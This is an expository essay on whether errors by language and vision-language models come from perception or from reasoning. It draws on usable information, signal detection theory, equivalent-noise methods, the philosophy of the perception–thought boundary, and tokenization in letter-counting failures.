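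In a smaller example, a picture shows two lamps, each red or green at random, and the question is whether their colors differ. Suppose the observer represents red as 1 and green as 0, and can only multiply each number by a weight, add the results and convert the sum into a probability. Whatever color one lamp is, the other differs from it half of the time, so no choice of weights helps. The observer's best rule is to say 50% every time. Its log loss is 1 bit with or without the picture, so the usable information is zero.

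Suppose an earlier step computes the product ab and passes it on with a and b. The lamps differ exactly when a + b − 2ab equals 1. This is a weighted sum of the three values, so the same observer can now answer perfectly. The multiplication has created a full bit of usable information, although the Shannon information is still 1 bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a representation can contain a fact in a form so nonlinear that a linear reader can extract little of it.

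Xu and colleagues require that V include the option of ignoring the input, which ensures that usable information is never negative on average. It can still be negative for a single case, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes. If an observer gives "red" a probability of ½ before seeing a photograph of a red lamp in odd evening light and ¼ afterward, the photograph contributed −1 bit. A model can therefore have plenty of usable information about lamps in general and still be misled by a particular photograph.

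### The boundary depends on the reader

The boundary between perception limits and reasoning limits depends on the computing power of whatever reads the representation. An observer with unlimited computing power could use nearly everything in the pixels, so most mistakes would count as reasoning limits. But an observer that can only add could not tell whether two lamps match, even from a representation that records both colours perfectly.

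Comparing two lamps takes the same computation as finding an edge in a picture, which means checking whether neighbouring points differ. Yet comparing the lamps looks like a small inference, while most people would call finding the edge seeing.

Whether information is usable depends on the system using it. A token, for example, completely identifies its letters, but only a system that has learned the token's spelling can recover them. The natural system to consider is the rest of the model. This fits the working definition of registering a distinction, which is having an internal state that later steps can use. But what the rest of the model can do with that state also varies. It can do more with a long chain of thought than with an immediate answer, and still more with a programming tool.

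The result depends on which reader the experimenter chooses. If the reader is too strong, it does the model's reasoning for it. For example, if a program can solve a whole puzzle from the pixels, the solution counts as "usable" in the raw picture, and every failure looks like bad reasoning. If the reader is too weak, it misses facts that the model's next layer could extract in one step. Researchers often compromise by using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on hidden states. The measure that Xu and colleagues propose is much easier to estimate from data than mutual information, which is hard to estimate for long lists of numbers such as hidden states. They consider it an advantage that researchers who use the measure must state which reader they chose. Researchers who claim that a model has a perception limit should therefore name the representation and the reader, much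 as they should name the amount of computation when they claim a reasoning limit.

### Poor discrimination and biased answers

Outsiders can see many models' answers but not their internal representations. Psychologists studying human observers had the same difficulty, and signal detection theory was one of their solutions. It assumes that the observer has some amount of evidence on each trial and answers "yes" when that evidence exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence in "yes" cases and in "no" cases, measured in units of the evidence's spread. The criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between those two averages.

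Suppose a model sees 100 pictures of overlapping circles and 100 of separate ones, and has to say whether the circles overlap. A hit is a "yes" to overlapping circles, and a false alarm is a "yes" to separate ones. If H and F are the rates of hits and false alarms, and z converts a rate into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

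Three imaginary models show what the formulas separate:

| Model | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp and balanced | 84% | 16% | 84% | 1.99 | 0 |
| Sharp but cautious | 50% | 2% | 74% | 2.05 | 1.03 |
| Blurred and balanced | 74% | 26% | 74% | 1.29 | 0 |

The last two models have the same accuracy but need different remedies. The cautious model separates the pictures as well as the best model does, and lowering its threshold for answering "yes" would bring its score to about 85%. Changing the blurred model's threshold would not help.

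Real models with similar accuracy can make opposite errors. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two small models tested on when to call a software tool. Their accuracies, averaged over cases that need the tool and cases that don't, are 0.65 and 0.64. But gemma-2-9b rarely calls the tool even when it should, while Phi-3.5-mini calls it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't.

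Dong and colleagues also built a test in which every question needs the same knowledge and only the situation changes. For example, a humidifier helps a very dry room and harms a dangerously wet one. A model that ignores the state of the room favours "yes" equally strongly in both cases. A model that is biased towards "yes" may give that answer in both cases but still favour it more strongly for the dry room. Across 44 open models, sensitivity generally rose with size within a family of models. The criterion was less predictable, and two releases of a Mistral model with the same number of parameters fell on opposite sides of neutral.

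Some of this caution had little to do with evidence. When the researchers changed the question to "Is using the tool a mistake?", so that "no" meant going ahead, they found that four of the sixteen models mainly preferred the word "no". The other twelve remained cautious even after the researchers allowed for that preference. Dong and colleagues also added a fixed list of numbers to the models' hidden states to make them readier to act, then trained models to imitate their own altered copies. In four models, this shifted the criterion without a significant change in sensitivity.

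The simple formula for d′ gives an infinite value when the hit rate is 100%, so researchers usually adjust extreme rates. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) counts refusals of unsafe requests as hits and refusals of safe ones as false alarms. It uses a standard correction that adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. With 100 hits out of 100, the corrected rate is 100.5/101, which has a z-value of about 2.58.

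A more serious problem is that the formulas assume the evidence is equally spread out in "yes" and "no" cases. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found unequal spreads in every model it examined. Suppose the evidence in "no" cases has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while in "yes" cases both are 2. With the threshold at 1, the formula gives a d′ of 1.5. Moving the threshold to 2 raises d′ to 2.0, although the model discriminates no better than before. Measuring performance at several thresholds avoids this mistake.

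Even a correctly measured d′ does not show whether a failure lies in perception or reasoning. The blurred model in the table may have an encoder that merges small gaps, or it may encode the gaps but compare them badly, and either would lower d′. Signal detection theory does rule out one other explanation, that the model is biased toward one answer.

A d′ reliably below zero is more revealing, because it means that the evidence points the wrong way. A bias towards one answer cannot cause this, since it shifts the threshold for all cases alike. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reports a case from pilot work in which models judged whether short German chat messages came from a person or an AI. GPT-5.4-mini's confidence ratings ranked a random AI message as more AI-like than a random human one only 20% to 34% of the time, depending on the prompt. A model that detected no difference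 would score 50%. Like the model that swaps blue and yellow, this one gave answers that were mostly wrong but still contained information about the truth. It may not have detected authorship itself. It may have relied on another feature, such as slang, that happened to be more common in the messages it took for AI.

### Measuring noise by adding noise

Denis Pelli, a vision scientist, developed a method that tries to split sensitivity into a part due to the input and a part due to the calculation. The idea comes from electrical engineering. An amplifier hisses slightly even when nothing is playing. An engineer can measure the hiss by feeding in noise of known strength, because added noise makes little difference until it is about as strong as the noise already there.

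Pelli and Farell (1999), in *Why use noise?*, apply this to people identifying faint letters:

1. Find the lowest contrast at which the observer can identify the letters on a blank background at some fixed level of accuracy, such as 64%. Convert it to energy, which is the squared contrast times the area of the letter. Call this threshold E₀.
2. Add white noise of strength N, meaning random changes in brightness that are independent from point to point, and find the new threshold E. The noise should be strong enough to at least double the threshold.
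3. Plot threshold energy against noise strength and draw a line through the two points.
4. Extend the line to the left until it reaches zero energy. The distance from there to the zero-noise point is the observer's equivalent input noise, Nₑ.
5. Compare the slope of the line with the slope for an ideal observer, a program that makes the best possible use of the noisy picture. The ideal slope divided by the observer's slope is the efficiency.

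The line has the equation

E = D (N + Nₑ)

where D is the slope, (E − E₀)/N. Setting N to zero gives E₀ = D Nₑ, so an observer can have a poor threshold on a blank background because of a noisy input, an inefficient calculation, or both. The threshold in noise shows which. In this invented example N is 10 and the ideal slope is 0.1:

| Observer | Threshold without noise | Threshold with noise | Slope | Equivalent noise | Efficiency |
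|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2 | 12 | 1 | 2 | 10% |
| Noisier input | 6 | 16 | 1 | 6 | 10% |
| Poorer calculation | 6 | 36 | 3 | 2 | 3.3% |

An ordinary eye test would give the last two observers the same result, because both need three times as much energy as the reference observer when there is no added noise. With added noise, the observer with the noisier input needs only a third more energy than the reference observer, while the one with the poorer calculation still needs three times as much.

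Equivalent noise and efficiency respond to different things, which is the best reason to take them seriously. Pelli and Farell found that equivalent noise was about the same for detecting a letter as for identifying it, although efficiency was ten times lower for detection. They also cite Raghavan's finding that equivalent noise was the same whether people identified one of 2 letters, 26 letters or 2,000 words. Efficiency hardly changed with how long a letter was visible or how far it was from the centre of gaze, but it varied tenfold between alphabets. Equivalent noise follows the viewing conditions and efficiency follows the task, as one would expect if perception and calculation are separable.

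### What can go wrong with the line

The method assumes that the internal noise behaves like noise added to the picture, that the signal passes through the system in proportion to its strength, and that the calculation stays the same when the contrast of the whole noisy picture changes. Pelli's chapter *The quantum efficiency of vision* (1990) calls this last assumption contrast invariance.

In *What Do Contrast Threshold Equivalent Noise Studies Actually Measure?*, Baldwin, Baker and Hess (2016) tested the assumption of proportionality. People are less sensitive to fine stripes than to coarse ones, and the standard analysis attributes much of this to greater internal noise. Baldwin and colleagues tested five observers with added noise and with a method that shows how responses grow with contrast. They concluded that the visual system responds more weakly to fine stripes, and that this only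 looks like extra noise because a weak signal is as hard to detect as a noisy one.

That objection is less damaging here than it sounds, because a signal that arrives too weak is still a loss on the input side. A related but more important problem is that ordinary white noise also stimulates parts of the visual system tuned to other patterns, and these suppress the response to the target. This suppression raises thresholds in noise, so it can make the slope steeper and be mistaken for poor calculation. Baldwin and colleagues used noise that avoided the suppression, and once they also accounted for the uneven responses, their observers' efficiency came close to ideal.

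Inattention can have a similar effect. *Modelling stochastic resonance in humans* (2017) shows mathematically that measured efficiency falls when an observer occasionally answers without regard to the stimulus. Equivalent noise may not be purely perceptual either, since Legge, Kersten and Burgess point out in *Contrast discrimination in noise* (1987) that it could come from an observer's decision threshold varying from trial to trial. The intercept and the slope are therefore well-defined measurements, but further evidence is needed to attribute one to perception and the other to calculation.

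### Equivalent noise in neural networks

Kumbhar, Sizikova and colleagues applied the method to an image network called MSDNet in *Anytime Prediction as a Model of Human Reaction Time* (2020). They had people and the network sort small grey pictures into ten categories, such as cats and trucks, with varying amounts of added noise. On a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, they estimated equivalent noise at a standard deviation of about 0.6 for the network and about 0.04 for people. The network was still far better at the task. Its accuracy with noise of 0.75 roughly matched a person's with noise of 0.06. Efficiency compares the squares of these values, so human efficiency was (0.06/0.75)², or about 0.6% of the network's.

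These numbers are rough because Kumbhar and colleagues estimated them from accuracy curves instead of measuring threshold energies, and because the human figures come from a single observer who knew the purpose of the experiment. They had also trained the network on noisy pictures. Small amounts of added noise have little effect on a network that has learned to filter noise out, and on these curves such a network looks the same as one with a lot of internal noise.

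It is also unclear what the network's own noise would be. *General aspects of internal noise in spiking neural networks* (2026) notes that in digital systems noise enters mainly through the inputs, unlike in networks built directly from physical components. A digital image classifier normally gives the same answer every time it gets the same picture. MSDNet's mistakes on clean pictures therefore come from what it has failed to learn about cats and trucks, and its "equivalent noise" means only that it performs as if its input were noisy.

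Choosing an ideal observer is also difficult, because nobody can calculate one for most realistic tasks. In *Identification of letters distorted by physiologically-inspired spatial scrambling*, Zhu and Baldwin (2026) used trained image networks as stand-ins. They distorted letters by displacing either whole stroke-like elements or the smaller parts within them. Measured by how much distortion they could tolerate relative to the networks, people were more efficient when whole elements were displaced. The order reversed when Zhu and Baldwin instead removed elements from the networks' pictures until the networks did as badly as people, so efficiency evidently depends on how one handicaps the reference observer.

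A vision-language model could take the same kind of test. An experimenter would vary the contrast of a letter and the noise around it, then ask easy and hard questions about the same pictures, such as which letter it is and which letter comes three places later in the alphabet. If the harder question made the line steeper but left the intercept unchanged, that would be good evidence of a separable input stage. The test is harder to adapt to text because, although random typing errors could serve as the noise, a word has no contrast to turn up until the model can read it.

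## Whether perceiving and reasoning can be separated in principle

Equivalent noise and efficiency can describe two separate stages only if perceiving and reasoning are different. Philosophers and psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether they are different even in people. If seeing is already a kind of reasoning, the question of which one failed may have no answer, for a person or a language model.

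### An illusion that survives knowing better

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines have the same length, but one ends in ordinary arrowheads and the other in reversed arrowheads that open outwards. The second line looks longer, even to somebody who has just measured both.

One person can therefore see the lines as unequal while believing they are equal. The philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed in 1983 that modules carry out perception, which would explain this. *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (Block, 2023) describes Fodor's modules as fast and automatic, with each handling one kind of information. They are also informationally encapsulated, meaning they can't use what the rest of the mind knows. On this account, the module that works out the lengths can't use the ruler measurement, so the lines still look unequal.

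Pylyshyn (1999), in *Is vision continuous with cognition?*, made the narrower claim that "early vision" is the only part of vision that beliefs cannot affect. Early vision works out the shapes and layout of surfaces from the light reaching the eyes. Beliefs can affect what comes before it, by directing attention to a place or a feature, and what comes after it, when the viewer identifies what he sees. For example, recognizing somebody as Ms Jones may depend on knowing her habits and where she is likely to be.

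Early vision can also contradict what every viewer knows. The Ames window is a trapezoid that turns in a full circle but appears to swing back and forth. If an experimenter fixes a rigid rod inside it, viewers see the rod go all the way round and so pass through the solid frame. Pylyshyn thinks the visual system has built-in rules about light and surfaces and does not use the general knowledge that solid objects block each other.

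Moore (1999) objected, in *Cognitive impenetrability of early vision does not imply cognitive impenetrability of perception*, that early vision is at best one component of perception. Pylyshyn agrees that beliefs affect vision as a whole, so part of the dispute is about what counts as perception. An illusion that persists after the viewer learns it is false shows only that one belief fails to change one appearance. Other beliefs might change other appearances, and psychologists have run hundreds of experiments to test this.

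### Do beliefs change what people see?

In 1947, Bruner and Goodman reported that children saw coins as larger than cardboard discs of the same size, and that poor children saw the coins as larger than rich children did. Later researchers could repeat the result only when children judged the coins from memory. Firestone and Scholl (2016) describe this history in *Cognition does not affect perception* and count more than 175 papers since 1995 that report similar effects. They think none of these papers provides compelling evidence that beliefs, desires or moods directly change what people see.

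Firestone and Scholl's best test is named after El Greco, whose painted figures are oddly long. An eye defect that stretched everything he saw can't explain this, as some people once thought, because it would have stretched his view of the canvas too, and the two distortions would have cancelled out. An earlier study had found that people rate a room as darker after thinking about their own unethical actions. Firestone and Scholl repeated it, but replaced the numerical rating scale with a set of grey patches. If guilt made things look darker, the patches would look darker too, and the effect should disappear. The effect remained, so it can't have been a change in how the room looked.

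Other effects had more ordinary causes. People wearing a heavy backpack judged a hill to be steeper because they had guessed what the experimenters wanted, and the effect disappeared when the experimenters gave them a believable reason for the backpack. People who threw darts badly judged the target to be smaller as an excuse for their throws, but not if they had been told beforehand that the darts were faulty.

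This is strong evidence against those effects, but it can't rule out every effect of belief on perception, and Block thinks some are real. For example, when noise replaces one sound in a recorded word, listeners still hear a complete word. The same recording can sound like "faster" or "factor" depending on the sentence around it, and brain measurements suggest that areas involved in thinking help determine which word listeners hear. Block doesn't think this removes the boundary, because two things can influence each other and still be different in kind, as plants and animals have done in their evolution.

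Attention is harder to classify. Firestone and Scholl compare it to moving one's eyes, which changes the input to vision but not the processing. Block finds the comparison strained because attention strengthens the brain's response to some parts of a scene, suppresses its response to others, and can change how things look. For example, a striped patch with 22% contrast can look the same as one with 28% contrast when the viewer attends to the fainter patch.

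### Seeing as unconscious inference

Hermann von Helmholtz, a nineteenth-century physicist and physiologist, thought that seeing is itself a kind of inference, one that people make without noticing. The light reaching the eye always fits more than one scene. A disc that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom could be a bump lit from above or a dent lit from below. In modern terms, the visual system should weigh the possibilities by Bayes' rule:

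P(scene | image) ∝ P(image | scene) × P(scene)

Suppose bumps and dents are equally common and light comes from above nine times out of ten. The image fits a bump lit from above exactly as well as a dent lit from below, so the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of the bump.

Predictive processing is a more ambitious theory of the same kind. In this theory, each level of the brain predicts the activity of the level below it, and the lower level sends back only the prediction errors. Beliefs and percepts are then both predictions at different levels of one hierarchy, and perceiving doesn't stop at any particular level. The philosopher Andy Clark, whom Firestone and Scholl quote, wrote in 2013 that the lines between perception and cognition become "fuzzy, perhaps even vanishing".

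But even if seeing is inference, it could be unaffected by what the viewer believes. If I tell you that the lamp is on the floor, you have excellent evidence that the disc is a dent. If your beliefs supplied the 9 to 1 odds, the disc should now look like a dent, but it doesn't. Pylyshyn points out that assumptions built into early vision keep operating even when the observer knows they are false of the scene, and that people can't state these assumptions or use them for anything else. Block adds that a Bayesian theory doesn't settle whether the probabilities are in the visual system or in thought. So Helmholtz may be right that seeing is inference but wrong that it is continuous with thinking. His view is also a reason to reserve the term "reasoning limit" for inferences from distinctions already registered.

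The philosophers of science Norwood Russell Hanson, Paul Feyerabend and Thomas Kuhn also doubted the boundary, because they thought that a scientist's theory affects every observation. Hanson asked whether Tycho Brahe, who thought that the sun goes round the earth, and Johannes Kepler, who thought that the earth turns, would see the same thing at dawn. According to Pylyshyn, the three often cited experiments from the movement that Bruner started, and much of that evidence has since been discredited. What a scientist reports seeing surely depends on theory, but two psychologists with rival theories of the Müller-Lyer illusion still see the same line as longer.

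### The chess master

A chess master sees a threat on the board that a novice has to work out move by move. If the master is perceiving what the novice infers, then the same fact can fall on either side of the boundary between perception and reasoning.

Chase and Simon found that chess masters remember positions from real games much better than beginners do, but are no better at remembering pieces placed at random, so their advantage isn't sharper eyesight. Pylyshyn concludes that masters have learned a large stock of patterns and use it to classify the board after early vision has finished. The experiment supports the claim about learned patterns, but it gives much less support to the claim that classification happens after early vision, because Pylyshyn already counts anything that draws on long-term memory as coming after early vision.

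Sorting day-old chicks by sex is a simpler case, though it takes years of practice to become expert. Biederman and Shiffrar worked out where the experts look and which features they look for, and novices given this information quickly became good at the task too. Much of the experts' apparent perceptual skill was therefore knowledge of where to look.

Through practice, a chess master comes to recognize at once what a novice has to work out step by step. Two language models can differ in a similar way, when one needs a long chain of thought for a problem that the other solves at once. Whether a task needs reasoning therefore depends on who or what is doing it. The distinction between perceiving and reasoning still holds for a given player at a given time, since a master who mistakes a bishop for a pawn makes a different error from one who overlooks what the bishop can do.

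### A boundary based on format

Block distinguishes perception from thought by format, without relying on encapsulation. He holds that perception is iconic, meaning roughly that it represents things as a picture does, with differences in the scene mirrored by differences in the representation. Thought can be discursive, like a sentence. A sentence can express that a lamp is not green, or that it is either red or amber, and a picture has no simple way to do either.

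Some of the evidence comes from infants. Babies of six to eleven months see colours and will look at an object whose colour differs from its background. But they normally don't use colour to form expectations about objects, although they can use shape for this. Block concludes that they perceive colours without having concepts of them. In a language model, the same pattern would count as a failure to use what it perceives. The infants may be able to think about colour but usually not bother to. That would weaken the conclusion about concepts, but not the evidence that they can see colour.

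Perception also has recognizable signatures. One is adaptation: after looking at a waterfall for a while, people see the rocks beside it drift upwards. In *Iconicity, 2nd-Order Isomorphism, and Perceptual Categorization*, Gross says that deeper features, such as iconic format, are supposed to explain why such signatures occur together. Experiments could then test whether chess masters literally see threats. If threats produced adaptation of their own, that would be a reason to think that masters do.

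Beck (2024), in *Between Perception and Thought*, objects that some thinking shares the format of perception. For example, people often decide whether a sofa will fit through a door by imagining it turning. *On Block's delineation of the border between seeing and thinking* goes further, arguing that large parts of cognition depend on iconic (picture-like) representations. Block answers that perception requires such representations, while thought can use them but doesn't need to.

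Beck proposes separating perceiving from reasoning by dependence on a stimulus instead. Seeing the red lines on a COVID test depends on the lines being there, while the judgement that you have COVID can outlast them. This criterion works well for people, who can look away from things, but it is less helpful for a language model, which usually has the whole input available until it finishes answering.

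### Seeing every line but not the duck

The duck-rabbit is a drawing that can look like a duck's head facing one way or a rabbit's head facing the other, with the duck's bill as the rabbit's ears. Ludwig Wittgenstein discussed it in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), where he also imagined "aspect-blind" people, who can't see something *as* something. In the extreme case, such a person sees every line of the drawing and can copy it perfectly, but can't see it as a duck or a rabbit.

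Someone who can't see the duck in a drawing has still registered all the lines, so she is unlike a colour-blind person. She hasn't obviously failed to reason either. If a friend tells her the drawing shows a duck, she will believe it and may work out which part must be the bill, but it still won't look like a duck to her. Knowledge can't produce the appearance here, just as it can't remove the Müller-Lyer illusion. Wittgenstein thought that noticing an aspect seems half seeing and half thinking.

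Research on how people switch between seeing the duck and seeing the rabbit gives some support to both halves. Switching can follow a shift of attention from one animal's mouth to the other's. But Block also cites findings that people switch between the two views of such figures more slowly while doing mental arithmetic or remembering seven digits, and that frontal lobe damage makes switching less frequent.

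Associative agnosia, which can follow brain damage, is the nearest real condition. People who have it can often copy a drawing well without knowing what it shows. A patient may know what dogs are and recognize one by touch, but not by sight. Block mentions an engineering geologist who could no longer recognize the digits 2 to 9, although he could read 0, 1 and letters and do arithmetic in his head. He invented new symbols for the eight digits and set up his computer to display them so he could keep working.

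The geologist had a perception limit by the criteria taken from colour blindness, because his arithmetic was intact and his failure disappeared when the same numbers were written with other shapes. The patient who copies the dog is harder to classify, and defenders of the boundary would disagree about her. Block counts her condition as a loss of high-level perception. Pylyshyn places identification after early vision, so on his account her early vision may be working normally.

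They can agree on every fact about the patient. She registers the difference between one line and another but doesn't register by sight the difference between a dog and a chair. A perception limit is always a limit on registering some particular distinction, and the aspect-blind person seems paradoxical only when that distinction is left unspecified. Likewise, a vision-language model that describes every stroke of a drawing correctly but can't name the animal has a perception limit for animals in drawings but not for strokes. If it can name the animal after reasoning from its own list of strokes, it is using a slow substitute for recognition, as the geologist did.

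### The argument from shared layers

Most language models are transformers, networks built from stacked attention layers. This suggests an argument that the diagnosis never has an answer:

1. There is a fact about whether perceiving or reasoning failed only if different parts of the system do them.
2. In a transformer, the same layers do both.
3. So when a transformer answers wrongly, there is no fact about which one failed.

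The second premise is at least partly false for many vision-language models. In a model like LLaVA, the vision encoder receives only the picture, so the wording of the question cannot change its output. The encoder is therefore fully encapsulated in Fodor's sense. If it gives a red lamp and a green lamp the same numbers, the model's failure to tell them apart clearly happened in the encoder.

But the encoder doesn't do all the perceiving. The two small models whose encoders kept enough information for BlindTest's circle task must have gone wrong later. They may have failed to extract the gap between the circles from the encoder's numbers, a step that can hardly be called reasoning. So a loss inside the encoder is enough for a perception limit, but one can also arise later. A text-only model has no part comparable to the encoder, unless one counts the table where it looks up the numbers for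 each token.

A bigger problem with the first premise is that it would apply to people too. Block describes a brain-imaging study by Bracci and Op de Beeck that used pictures of animals, tools and other things in various shapes. Early visual areas responded mostly to shape and prefrontal areas mostly to category, but most of the brain showed a mixture. Some researchers conclude from such results that there is no real boundary between perceiving and reasoning. Block replies with the example of a computer. Early machines kept data and programs in separate registers, while modern ones can spread both throughout the machine. Data and programs are still distinct in modern machines because the distinction depends on what each does, not where it is stored.

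An accounts clerk uses the same brain to read an invoice and to add it up. If the total is wrong, his manager can ask him to copy out the figures to see whether he misread a 7 as a 1 or read the figures correctly and added them badly. There is a definite answer even though one brain did both jobs.

The clerk's example shows that a shared mechanism can do two separable jobs, but not that a given transformer does. The clerk has the figures in mind before he has the total, whereas a network could learn to go from a photograph of a junction to "may go" or "may not go" without ever having a state that represents the colour of the lamp by itself. If it then got a photograph wrong, it would be pointless to ask whether it had missed the colour or misapplied the rule, and for that failure the argument's conclusion would be close to true. The first premise should therefore be weakened to require an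 internal state that represents what the system has registered separately from what it concludes, rather than different parts for the two jobs. Finding out whether a model has such a state requires examining it.

### The argument from redescription

The other argument applies to any system:

1. Whenever a conclusion follows from an input, the input has some pattern that makes it follow.
2. A system that fails to draw the conclusion has failed to respond to that pattern.
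3. Failing to respond to a pattern in the input is failing to perceive it.
4. So every failure to reason is also a failure to perceive, and the diagnosis is empty.

Suppose somebody thinks 391 is prime. It equals 17 × 23, so we could say he failed to see the pattern of divisibility in it. The first premise is trivially true, because we can always define a pattern as "whatever makes the conclusion follow", and the second premise adds little to it.

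The argument depends mainly on its third premise, and that premise depends on what "in the input" means. If the phrase covers everything that anybody could compute from the input, then perceiving a number includes perceiving its factors, and good enough perception would make mathematical reasoning unnecessary. The definition of a perception limit has the same problem, because it also refers to distinctions present in the input. Usable information partly solves this problem, since it requires the researcher to specify the reader that has to extract the distinction.

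Separating perceiving from reasoning also requires fixing the boundary between them before the test. An examiner testing why a model loses at chess can write down in advance that perceiving the board means registering which piece stands on which square. She then shows the model a picture of a position and asks it to list the pieces and their squares. If the model puts a bishop on the wrong square, and its move would have been good with the bishop there, the failure is a perception limit. If the list is right and the model overlooks a threat, perception in her sense is not to blame. The model may have reasoned badly, or it may have ignored one of the listed pieces when it chose its move, which would be a failure of use. A critic can still say that the model "didn't see" the threat, but this doesn't change the result, because the examiner's definition of perceiving covers only where the pieces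 stand.

The El Greco test worked for the same reason. Firestone and Scholl decided what a real change in perception would predict before they looked at the grey patches, so nobody could later call a surviving effect perceptual.

Another examiner might draw the boundary differently and count recognizing which pieces attack which as part of perceiving the board, as a chess master might prefer. The overlooked threat could then be a perception limit. Both diagnoses can be correct, because the first predicts that giving the model a correct list of pieces won't help, while the second predicts that giving it a list of attacks will. A diagnosis that depends on a stated boundary is still informative, but it makes little sense to ask whether a failure was *really* perceptual without stating a boundary.

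A perception limit in the strict sense, where two inputs have produced the same representation, is not a failure to infer. Helmholtz's view that perception involves unconscious inference therefore doesn't justify calling every failure to see a failure to infer.

### Models trained on images and text together

These replies are weakest for models without a separate vision encoder. Some developers instead train a single network on images and text together, so image patches and words pass through the same layers from the start.

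In such a network, the order of the prompt may determine whether the question can affect perception. Attention in most language models carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the hidden states of the picture's patches can depend on the question only if the question comes first. If a model answers better with the question first, the scores alone can't show whether its perception improved or its reasoning started earlier. Knowing the question may have helped the model keep the relevant detail of the picture, or the model may have started to work out the answer while processing the patches.

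Fixing the boundary beforehand still works for behaviour, since an examiner can ask any model to list the pieces on a board, but it is harder to apply inside the network. With a separate encoder, researchers have an obvious place to check what the model has received. In a jointly trained network, they might find no trace of the pieces in an early layer, then find them in a later layer together with half of the attacks between them. No layer would then represent only the perceived board. Training makes the two abilities even harder to separate, because practice at chess problems adjusts the same layers that process the image patches, so a better score afterwards could come from either perception or reasoning.

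By Block's criterion, a robot whose camera wrote sentence-like descriptions directly into its reasoning would have thoughts caused by light but no perception. If a jointly trained model represents image patches in a sentence-like format, it can't have a perception limit in Block's sense, however badly it reads a picture. Nobody has established which format such models use. *Seeing fast and thinking slow*, Firestone and Ian Phillips's review of Block's book, leaves open whether the signatures of perception extend to artificial systems. The functional definition doesn't depend on either answer, since it requires only that later steps can use the distinction, but it also gives no reason to expect a jointly trained network to have one natural place where perceiving ends.

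## Letters, digits and pixels inside tokens

For text, researchers can look up exactly what a model receives, because the tokenizer outputs a list of numbers. That makes letter counting a good test of whether perception failures can be distinguished from reasoning failures. In 2024, chatbots became notorious for answering that "strawberry" has two r's, and people still disagree about whether the models couldn't see the letters or couldn't count them.

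### From string to answer

Suppose somebody asks GPT-4o "How many R's are in strawberry?" The tokenizer turns the question into eight numbers, starting with 5299 for "How" and 1991 for "many". The word "strawberry", with the space before it, becomes 101830. The model uses this number only to look up a list of numbers, and neither the number nor the list has a separate part for each of the ten letters. The model answers wrongly if it gives "2" a higher probability than "3".

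Small details, such as whether a space comes before a word, change how the tokenizer splits it. Without a space in front, "strawberry" typically becomes "st", "raw" and "berry", according to *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025). *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (Conde, Martínez and colleagues, 2025) gives the pieces as "str", "raw" and "berry", which is an error because those pieces contain four r's and the word has three. Splits also differ between models. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) reports that "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes nine tokens for Claude but five for Gemini or Grok.

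### The argument that models cannot see letters

A person can look at the word and count its letters. A model that receives token 101830 has no letters in its input, so it must rely on something it learned about that token to do a task that would be trivial if it received characters. It may have memorized that the token has three r's, or it may have memorized the spelling and can count from that. It can even work out a spelling from indirect evidence, such as typing errors, words in capitals (which the tokenizer cuts differently) and computer code that splits words. An early version of this argument, that the model could answer only by memorizing the number of r's, was therefore too strong.

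Numbers used to cause similar trouble. Older tokenizers split them according to how common they were, so 1945 might be one token and 945 two. To add 1 to 2020, GPT-3 had to learn that the token for "2020" plus the token for "1" gives the tokens for "20" and "21", which helped little with other sums. Newer tokenizers split numbers into groups of fixed length, typically one digit in small models and three in large ones, counting from the right. The sum 12345 + 678 then becomes 12|345 + 678. The last groups line up and add to 1,023, so the model writes 023, carries 1, and gets 13|023. If the digits were grouped from the left, 12345 would become 123|45, and 678 would line up with neither group. Models are much better at arithmetic now, but they are also larger and better trained, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to tokenizers.

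The argument is weaker for images. Llama 3.2 Vision appears to use patches of 14 by 14 pixels, with three colour values of 8 bits each per pixel, and to represent each patch by 4,096 numbers. Even if each of those numbers could reliably take only three values, which is about 1.58 bits, the whole patch would fit:

pixels: 14 × 14 × 3 × 8 = 4,704 bits

representation: 4,096 × 1.58 ≈ 6,472 bits

This estimate measures the representation's capacity, and the encoder's training determines what it actually holds. Patch boundaries can also cause problems. In the game Pokémon Red, most figures are 16 pixels wide, so a 14-pixel grid cuts through them and the model has to put each one together from several patches.

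The image encoder computes a patch's embedding from its pixels, so it can represent patches that weren't in its training data. But the model looks up a token's embedding in a table, and that embedding reflects the token's spelling only to the extent that training encoded it.

### Spelling the word first

GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, counted the r's in "strawberry" correctly when a user told it to write the letters one per line and keep a running count. Critics of the argument compare the model to a person who hears the word spoken and doesn't see any letters either, but knows how to spell the word and how to count. They think the model has both abilities but doesn't combine them unless someone tells it to.

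The model's total was correct, but its working contained an error. It wrote nothing beside the first r, labelled the A on the next line as the first r, and then labelled the other two r's correctly. The label may have come a line late, or the model may already have been working toward the answer 3. *State Stream Transformer (SST)* gives an example of the opposite mistake. A model correctly wrote S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y, then reported seeing one R, and finally answered that there were two. The letters were separate in its own text, so the tokenizer is very unlikely to have caused the wrong total.

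Defenders of the argument reply that recalling a spelling is different from reading it. They looked for a token that people almost never spell out and found "riedenheit", part of German words such as "Zufriedenheit" (contentment), which is a single token for GPT-4o. When a user asked ChatGPT to spell it, the model treated it as a mistake and spelled "Zufriedenheit" instead. If the string starts with a capital R or has a space in front, the tokenizer splits the same ten letters into three more common pieces, and ChatGPT spelled those versions correctly. Anyone reading the letters would find all these versions equally easy to spell.

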